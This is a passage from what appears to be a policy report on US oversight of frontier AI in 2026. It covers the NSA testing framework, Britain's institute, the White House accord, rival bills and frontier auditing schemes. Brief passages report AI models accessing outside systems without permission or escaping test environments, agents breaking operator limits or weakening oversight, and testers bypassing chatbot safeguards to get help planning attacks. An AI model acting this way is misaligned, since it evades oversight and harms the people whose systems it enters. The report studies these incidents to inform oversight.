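On 4 August the White House presented its draft framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration said it did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

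Some details came out through people who had attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework excludes open models. On the day developers learned of this, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion fits that aim, since a review could slow American open models while Chinese ones kept spreading. But it leaves a serious security gap, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release.

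The administration has not clearly explained the secrecy. Keeping the benchmark itself classified is reasonable on security grounds. The test tasks could show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the NSA considers feasible and which weaknesses it knows about. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. OpenAI had this problem with Astra's ExploitBench score.

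These reasons do not justify hiding the rest of the framework. The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish how many days a review takes, how a developer can dispute a result and what qualifications a trusted partner needs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) helped to lead a letter to Trump on 9 September from 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. The organisations accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential but asked the government to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing a framework only with the largest developers could disadvantage smaller and open-source ones and contribute to regulatory capture.

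Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said the country could not regulate its most important technology with secret, voluntary rules. American regulators are more open in other fields. The federal road safety agency, for example, publishes its crash-test results and sets public standards for cars, and even China's test for chatbots has a published pass mark.

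Critics also object to the NSA director's role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark left out an important type of attack, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and the official who had approved the benchmark would then confirm the result. The order gives the director "such a determination", which critics generally take to mean both setting the general threshold and judging each model, though it could mean only one of these.

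The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department ask federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to check the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The proposal would bring in experts who could see the classified material and challenge it. But many of the centres depend on the Defense Department for funding, so they would be less independent of the government than of developers.

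### Britain's larger institute

Britain also called its office the AI Safety Institute at first, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but it has far more resources.

| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a government loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
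| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None |
| Leadership in autumn 2026 | An acting director who also runs NIST | Its own director, Henry de Zoete |
| Flaws credited to it in the mid-2026 reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several in each report |

Two comparisons suggest a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, and ABC News puts CAISI's basic $10 million at about an eighth of it.

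Developers' model reports are the best evidence that Britain's spending on testing produces results. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. A company has little reason to credit a government tester with finding flaws in its product unless the findings were real. The reports are weaker evidence that the companies fixed those flaws.

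Developers say they have changed safeguards in response to earlier findings of this kind. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that an attack devised by British and American government testers had led it to restructure one of its defences against misuse. OpenAI reported that month that it had taken one working day or less to fix two security flaws found by CAISI. CAISI could therefore do useful work with a small staff, and its absence from the 2026 reports may be due more to that year's turmoil than to any lack of skill among its testers.

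The British institute's influence also comes from its place in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director. Officials who do have legal powers are therefore likely to hear about its results. In the United States, similar ties between testing and intelligence agencies have formed mainly through the NSA, outside CAISI.

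But the British institute depends on American companies for the models it tests. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the American government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted time to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying only certain American organisations had access. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee about the lack of access, but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

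The American request makes sense on security grounds. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation with access increases the chance of a leak before American agencies can repair their systems. But delaying British access until after a model's launch would also leave American users less protected, because the British testers had been finding flaws that CAISI had not.

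### Scientists, security agencies and the White House

Three groups in the American government have competed to judge frontier models. NIST and its testing centre have expertise in measurement and a tradition of publishing their methods. The NSA has skilled hackers, classified knowledge of real attacks and staff with security clearances. White House officials have the president's authority, which they used in 2026 to remove the centre's director and stop its reports.

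Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the strongest formal position. Officials had planned a classified testing role for the agency before Trump signed the order, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Using hacking as the measure of a frontier model suited the NSA's skills better than a broader measure would have, an advantage of the kind Abbott's theory predicts when rival experts define a problem. In late August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part in the programme, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That is considerably more than the order gives the NSA, because the framework covers only some closed models and depends on developers' consent.

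The scientists still influence technical guidance. On 16 October, the centre, the NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices, which define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. An unauthorised payment could count, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into the action. The practices cover near misses separately so that companies can learn from them. The definition is much broader than California's definition of loss of control, which requires a death or injury, but the federal agencies cannot penalise anyone who ignores their practices.

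By then the testing centre had another new name. On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. The other members named in Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. None of them is from the Commerce Department, where CAISSI is based.

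CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. ABC News reported in November, citing two former government officials, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the president's staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The critics have the stronger evidence so far, because the White House had already stopped the centre's reports. Any increase in funding depends on Congress, where bills to expand the centre and give it a permanent legal basis are pending.

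Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in covert tests in spring 2026 and published the results in November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

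## The White House accord of September 2026 and its rivals in Congress

American officials spent most of 2026 testing frontier models without the legal power to require the tests. On 29 September, President Trump took a different approach and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with six technology companies. Its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the contents better than the title does, because the agreement covers the checks that each company should run on its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, have also proposed federal rules for frontier developers, as have members of Congress.

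### Four layers of checks

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the text, they agreed that each company should put four "layers of controls and audits" in place:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers. They should also ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
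2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

If an AI agent tries to reach a computer outside its test environment, the company's monitors should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should find out why and have the fault repaired. The auditor would test whether the alarm works in other cases, and the directors would hear about faults that nobody had fixed. Large banks divide risk control in a similar way.

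The clause about hacking responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The signatories disagreed about how far companies should coordinate. Mark Zuckerberg wanted each company to answer for its own products, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already planning a joint standards body. The accord accommodates both positions by beginning with the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and ending with a promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

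Several guests left the White House without signing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, AMD chief executive Lisa Su and two executives of the data company Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft have their own safety frameworks, so this leaves two companies with relevant experience outside the promised meetings.

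### What the signatories left open

The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", which makes the company's intentions the standard. If one developer planned to monitor every action its agents take and another planned to sample one action in a hundred, an auditor could approve both as long as each followed its plan. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 have the same weakness. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

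Companies don't have to publish audit results and face no penalty for breaking the accord, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Bank supervisors have been firmer about the same kind of danger. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) objected that the companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. CFIUS negotiates binding security agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company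 has broken such a sentence. The signatories used "will" only when they promised to meet.

The point about wording is slightly overstated, since the companies also wrote that each is "committed to doing this". But the accord still fails the tests of verification and enforcement. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but nothing in the four layers lets one company examine another.

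Other laws could give the promises some force. In 2023, Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive practices, could use the records companies keep under voluntary commitments as evidence. By that reasoning, a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk an FTC case in 2026. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so he should hear early about broken promises, but he would have to act against a deal that his own task force manages. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

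California's SB 53 may constrain large developers more than the accord does, because it requires them to follow their own published frameworks. If a company's framework says that an external auditor checks its controls every year, dropping the auditor could break state law, even though it would break no enforceable federal commitment. Judges might also use the accord in negligence cases. Six leading companies have declared in writing that these audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future", which a claimant could cite as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

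### The pledges of 2023 and the Paris Call

The Biden White House obtained similar promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others joined later, including Apple, whose commitment the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to test their systems' security, internally and with outsiders, and to report publicly on the systems' abilities, limits, safety evaluations and effects on matters such as bias.

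The 2023 promises were therefore broader and included publication, while the 2026 signatories gave the outside examiner a more definite job and made directors responsible for following up on the results. Neither group settled who the examiner should be. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in July 2023 that the companies had not specified who would audit the technology or hold them accountable.

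The companies that made the earlier promises meant them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* warned that American legislation might take a long while. More than three years later, Congress still has not passed such legislation, which is a reason to doubt that the remark about codifying the 2026 accord will soon lead to a law.

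The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has a wider membership but equally little force. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Sharing alerts would let one developer learn from another's accident, which the Washington text does not specifically provide for.

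### Supporters and critics

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves important questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start and said the companies would do more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between safety and innovation.

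Self-regulation has advantages. The companies know their own systems and can put controls in place within months, while a standards committee may need years. Reports to a board committee also make it harder for directors to plead ignorance if shareholders sue after an accident. But these benefits depend on a company wanting to find its faults, and the accord does little about a company that does not.

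Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, summarised the deal as an agreement by the companies not to be regulated. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets the companies define safety on their own terms. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar argument in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), adding that the companies can also decide the scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers that drives unsafe decisions.

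Critics can also point to the companies' own earlier requests. In mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow development until safeguards caught up. He wanted mandatory transparency, outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside each company. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Nautilus. Two weeks later, all three companies signed an accord that included no legislation, slowdown or permanent evaluators. Amodei said after the meeting that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

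Trump's opposition to federal legislation probably explains much of the gap, because the companies could sign only what he would accept. They also had commercial reasons to welcome a weak text, so their public requests for regulation are poor evidence of which bill they would support, and their own proposals to Congress are better evidence.

### The first deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December its members met the signatories. Musk had signed for xAI, but the White House now listed his company SpaceX instead. The task force and the signatories agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls.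 CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that an independent board committee "will aim" to review compliance by the same date.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask each company on 1 January whether it has an auditor and who it is. But the companies had only four weeks to hire one. An auditor who starts in December will also arrive before the minimum standards have to exist, and the directors may hold their review on the day those standards take effect. Neither the auditor nor the directors could learn much by then about whether the controls work in practice.

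Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every December deadline and not receive an auditor's conclusions for a year. The standards due in January are each company's internal ones, so the regular meetings have not yet produced a common standard.

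Some signatories will have to change more than others. OpenAI already has a board committee that oversees its safety decisions, and Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. For them, the main question is whether the new auditor will examine how well the safeguards work.

### Who would write the standard under a federal law

Two of the federal proposals are specific enough to set beside the voluntary pledges.

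| Document | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What happens if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of 2023 | Each company, within broad shared promises | Company staff and unspecified outsiders | No penalty |
| Accord of 2026 | Each company, with joint meetings on best practice | An auditor the company hires | No penalty |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Each developer writes its safety plan, and the law sets the danger level for a halt | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department can ask a federal judge to halt the model |
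| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Independent examiners inside the companies | Consequences for companies that hide known risks |

Anthropic's bill grew out of a policy framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. Unlike California's law, the framework would cover a well-funded company before it had much revenue, because of the spending test.

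Under the bill, covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours. Under the accord, an auditor who found such a risk would report it to the company's board.

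The power to stop a model is narrow. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge in Washington would then decide, and no other agency could suspend the model. According to Baker Botts, no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale, but the test concerns what a model is likely to do next, so an incident that caused little harm could still serve as evidence.

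Anthropic has a direct interest in that procedure. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of its models off the market and published no technical case for the decision. If the bill's limits also applied to export controls, officials would have to persuade a judge before doing this again. That requirement would protect developers from arbitrary or political decisions, but it could also slow the response to a model already causing harm.

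*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would take the central decision away from developers. It proposes a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own compulsory safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for putting it into practice.

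This scale is based on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Both work well partly because the hazard, such as a virus or a measurable amount of radioactive material, is fairly stable. An AI model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions that people give it, so agencies would have to reassess its level after release. The comparison is still useful because officials also had to set the nuclear and biosafety limits before they had a complete record of accidents.

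The examiners would work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at the largest banks and nuclear plants. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories to monitor work in progress. An on-site examiner could see a skipped test before a release, rather than afterwards as a yearly auditor would. OpenAI has accepted embedded evaluators in principle, but not government limits on what its models may do.

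Staffing would be a serious obstacle, since the government's own testing centre already struggles to compete with the companies' salaries. An agency that cannot recruit enough specialists might end up copying its hazard levels from the developers' frameworks, in which case having the agency set them would make little difference.

The proposal's third part concerns liability. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk. Closing that gap would give injured people a remedy that doesn't depend on an agency's willingness to act.

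OpenAI published its own blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, warning of cyberattacks, biological misuse and early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. According to Khan's analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Altman met congressional leaders the same week, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act.

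A sequel, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposes that developers follow "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability, while stronger public institutions evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI wants security duties to extend beyond developers to the companies that host models, the businesses that build on them, and users. It argues for agreeing on basic safeguards now and strengthening them as models become more capable. Governments could act quickly on that plan, but a developer that supports modest rules at first may later oppose strict ones.

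### Why state law is the bargaining point

Federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. This is called pre-emption. Developers want it so that they don't have to follow different rules in each state. California, for example, usually allows 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. Many supporters of stricter rules oppose pre-emption because the states have passed the only American laws written to bind frontier developers.

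Pre-emption is therefore the most valuable thing Congress can offer developers in exchange for new federal duties. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws without imposing such duties, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only if the federal law let states be stricter. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In return, it would require outside evaluation nationwide, which neither California nor New York does.

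That trade looks reasonable, but its value depends on who enforces the federal rules. State attorneys general can sue a developer under their own laws whether or not the president approves. If only the Commerce Department could halt a model, an administration that did not want to use that power could leave the law unenforced. In June the White House stopped its testing centre from publishing assessments, which suggests this risk is real. An override limited to disclosure, evaluation and reporting might still allow cases like California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on older and more general laws.

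Supporters of a federal law also disagree about which rules should replace the states'. Scott Wiener would be content with his California statute as the national standard, but Americans for Responsible Innovation would not. OpenAI's harmonised frameworks could satisfy either side, depending on how strict they were.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technology had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Obernolte had chaired that task force, so the remark was a poor sign for his draft. A bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

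Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. New York's law takes effect on 1 January. Illinois' law, which requires outside evaluation, also takes effect that month, so some developers may soon be legally required to do part of what the accord's signatories promised voluntarily.

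## Auditors and licensed engineers: attempts to form a profession

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors, but nobody has established what qualifies a person to audit a frontier developer. A company could choose a testing non-profit, a security firm, an accountancy firm or a certification body, and each would look for different faults.

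Theories of professional closure should fit this contest better than the other contests, because they are about occupations. In the others, companies wrote the safety frameworks, committees wrote the formal standards and government agencies ran the tests. Here, people who do a particular kind of work want authority over it, as American doctors did, and some want the state to keep unqualified competitors out. Auditors would judge developers from outside, while licensed engineers would work for the developers but also answer to their profession.

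### What an audit of a frontier developer would cover

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and more than 40 co-authors set out a detailed plan for auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They want auditors to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

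Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one part can still mislead. For example, a filter might work well on the public product while engineers use an unfiltered copy of the same model internally.

Brundage and his co-authors grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels". If a developer claimed that its classifiers block nearly all requests for help with making a pathogen, an auditor at a low level would test the classifiers and largely trust the company's account of where it uses them. At a higher level, the auditor would also read internal records, interview staff and look for copies of the model that run without the classifiers. Only an audit at the top level could rule out that the company had faked the evidence in a way that mattered.

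The group recommends the lowest level, which it calls the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so an auditor hired this December cannot promise to detect deliberate deception by a developer.

Even the second level requires much more access than outsiders usually get. Depending on the audit, the auditors might need to see a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, and the minutes of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Findings would also expire, and the auditors would have to look again if a developer released a new model or had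 a serious accident.

Under the plan, organisations that evaluate AI would set up the accreditation programme, with its basic certificate and specialist endorsements. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" above them could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The plan's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models, and someone from the product-testing company UL Solutions. Practitioners usually gain from the entry requirements they propose for their own field, but few other people know enough to write these, and the government's final say limits the conflict of interest.

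### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

A developer has little reason to pay for an examination that might embarrass it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection as an incentive. Governments would authorise private bodies to check that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the fraudster but would have little or no claim against the developer.

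Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, methods and technical standards, because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. He also wants the rules to apply to companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly. Lawmakers also set computing thresholds before companies began to rely on heavy additional training, so the thresholds missed some of the most capable models.

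Competition could let a developer choose the most lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. The legal protection would also deprive victims of misuse, who never agreed to the exchange, of a possible source of compensation. The exchange benefits the public only if certifiers demand more care than courts would, and nobody can judge that before the certifiers exist.

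California's legislature considered a version of this idea in a bill, SB 813, and removed most of it. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such certifiers under the name "independent verification organisations". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, the 2025 version could have protected the developers of certified models in civil suits. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

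Governor Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and its two standards. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the law is "relevant" but "not conclusive", so a judge or jury can weigh it like other evidence of reasonable care. Fathom thus won official recognition for certifiers, but without the legal protection that would have brought them customers or the standards they would have applied.

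### Who may audit, and from when

No American government yet licenses, designates or registers auditors of frontier AI. Legislators have passed or proposed several schemes, most of which will start in 2028 or later.

| Measure | Who may do the work | Must developers hire them? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Any independent third party that can show competence | Yes, large developers, every year | Law signed; audits begin in 2028 |
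| California SB 813 | Verification organisations that the state designates | No | Law signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | No | Law signed; register due by January 2029 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Not decided | No | Legislature ordered a feasibility study |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Federally licensed organisations for the very largest developers, independent auditors for other large ones | Yes | Not passed |

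In July 2026, Illinois had the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't have to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that fails to hire one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The signed act also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas the version that CSIS compared gave them 15 days.

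The Illinois auditor has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The act lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds, so a company with a lax framework could follow it faithfully and receive a good report. Auditors need not belong to a particular occupation or hold a licence or degree, but they must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but not for frontier AI testing.

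California's AB 1405 comes closer to a legal monopoly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only auditors registered with the Government Operations Agency may offer, sell or carry out an audit of the AI controls that state law requires. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and a written procedure that cites the standards it uses. The agency can remove an auditor for misconduct, but it must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Registration doesn't involve an exam, so it will do little to create the shared training that closure theorists consider essential.

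AB 1405 lets accountants meet its rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's existing ones. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy, which already licenses them. People who test models for dangerous capabilities know more about the models than accountants do, but their field is newer and has no professional rules or licensing board of its own, and the agency itself will investigate complaints about them.

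A Virginia bill would have created a licence for verification organisations (Legilist, *SB 384*, 2026). The act only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible and what effects it would have (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a federal system in which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would license verification organisations and could revoke a licence for obsolete methods or a serious loss of independence. Unlike the Illinois auditors, the licensed organisations would also judge whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, a question that California and Illinois leave to developers.

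Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. Other large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks.

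Fathom welcomed the bill because it would set one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and let competing verifiers improve their methods. But "adequate" is as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Unless the licensing department defines the word, the verifiers will, and their definitions may differ.

Another concern in the newsletter is that a shortage of licensed verifiers could delay releases as effectively as a ban. The bill would require a yearly study of the verifier market, which would reveal a shortage but not end it. Representative Josh Gottheimer objects to relying on third-party audits alone and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

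Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In late November he still hoped the House would approve the bill before the new Congress begins.

### What an accredited certificate covers

Certification bodies already have a working system for AI, though it serves a different purpose. In July 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body checks the certifier. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026.

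A customer who sees a certificate on a frontier developer's website can therefore trace it back to the certifier, which examined the developer's management system, and to the accreditation body, which examined the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 makes it less likely that an incompetent auditor issued the certificate, but the developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the audit does not assess what the model can do.

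The system also accredits firms instead of licensing people. If an auditor at a certification body did careless work, the accreditation body could suspend the firm's accreditation, but no professional tribunal could bar the auditor from the occupation. Accreditation is nonetheless the only one of these arrangements operating today, so certification bodies would have a head start if a legislature later wanted to extend an existing system to frontier models.

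### The case for licensing engineers

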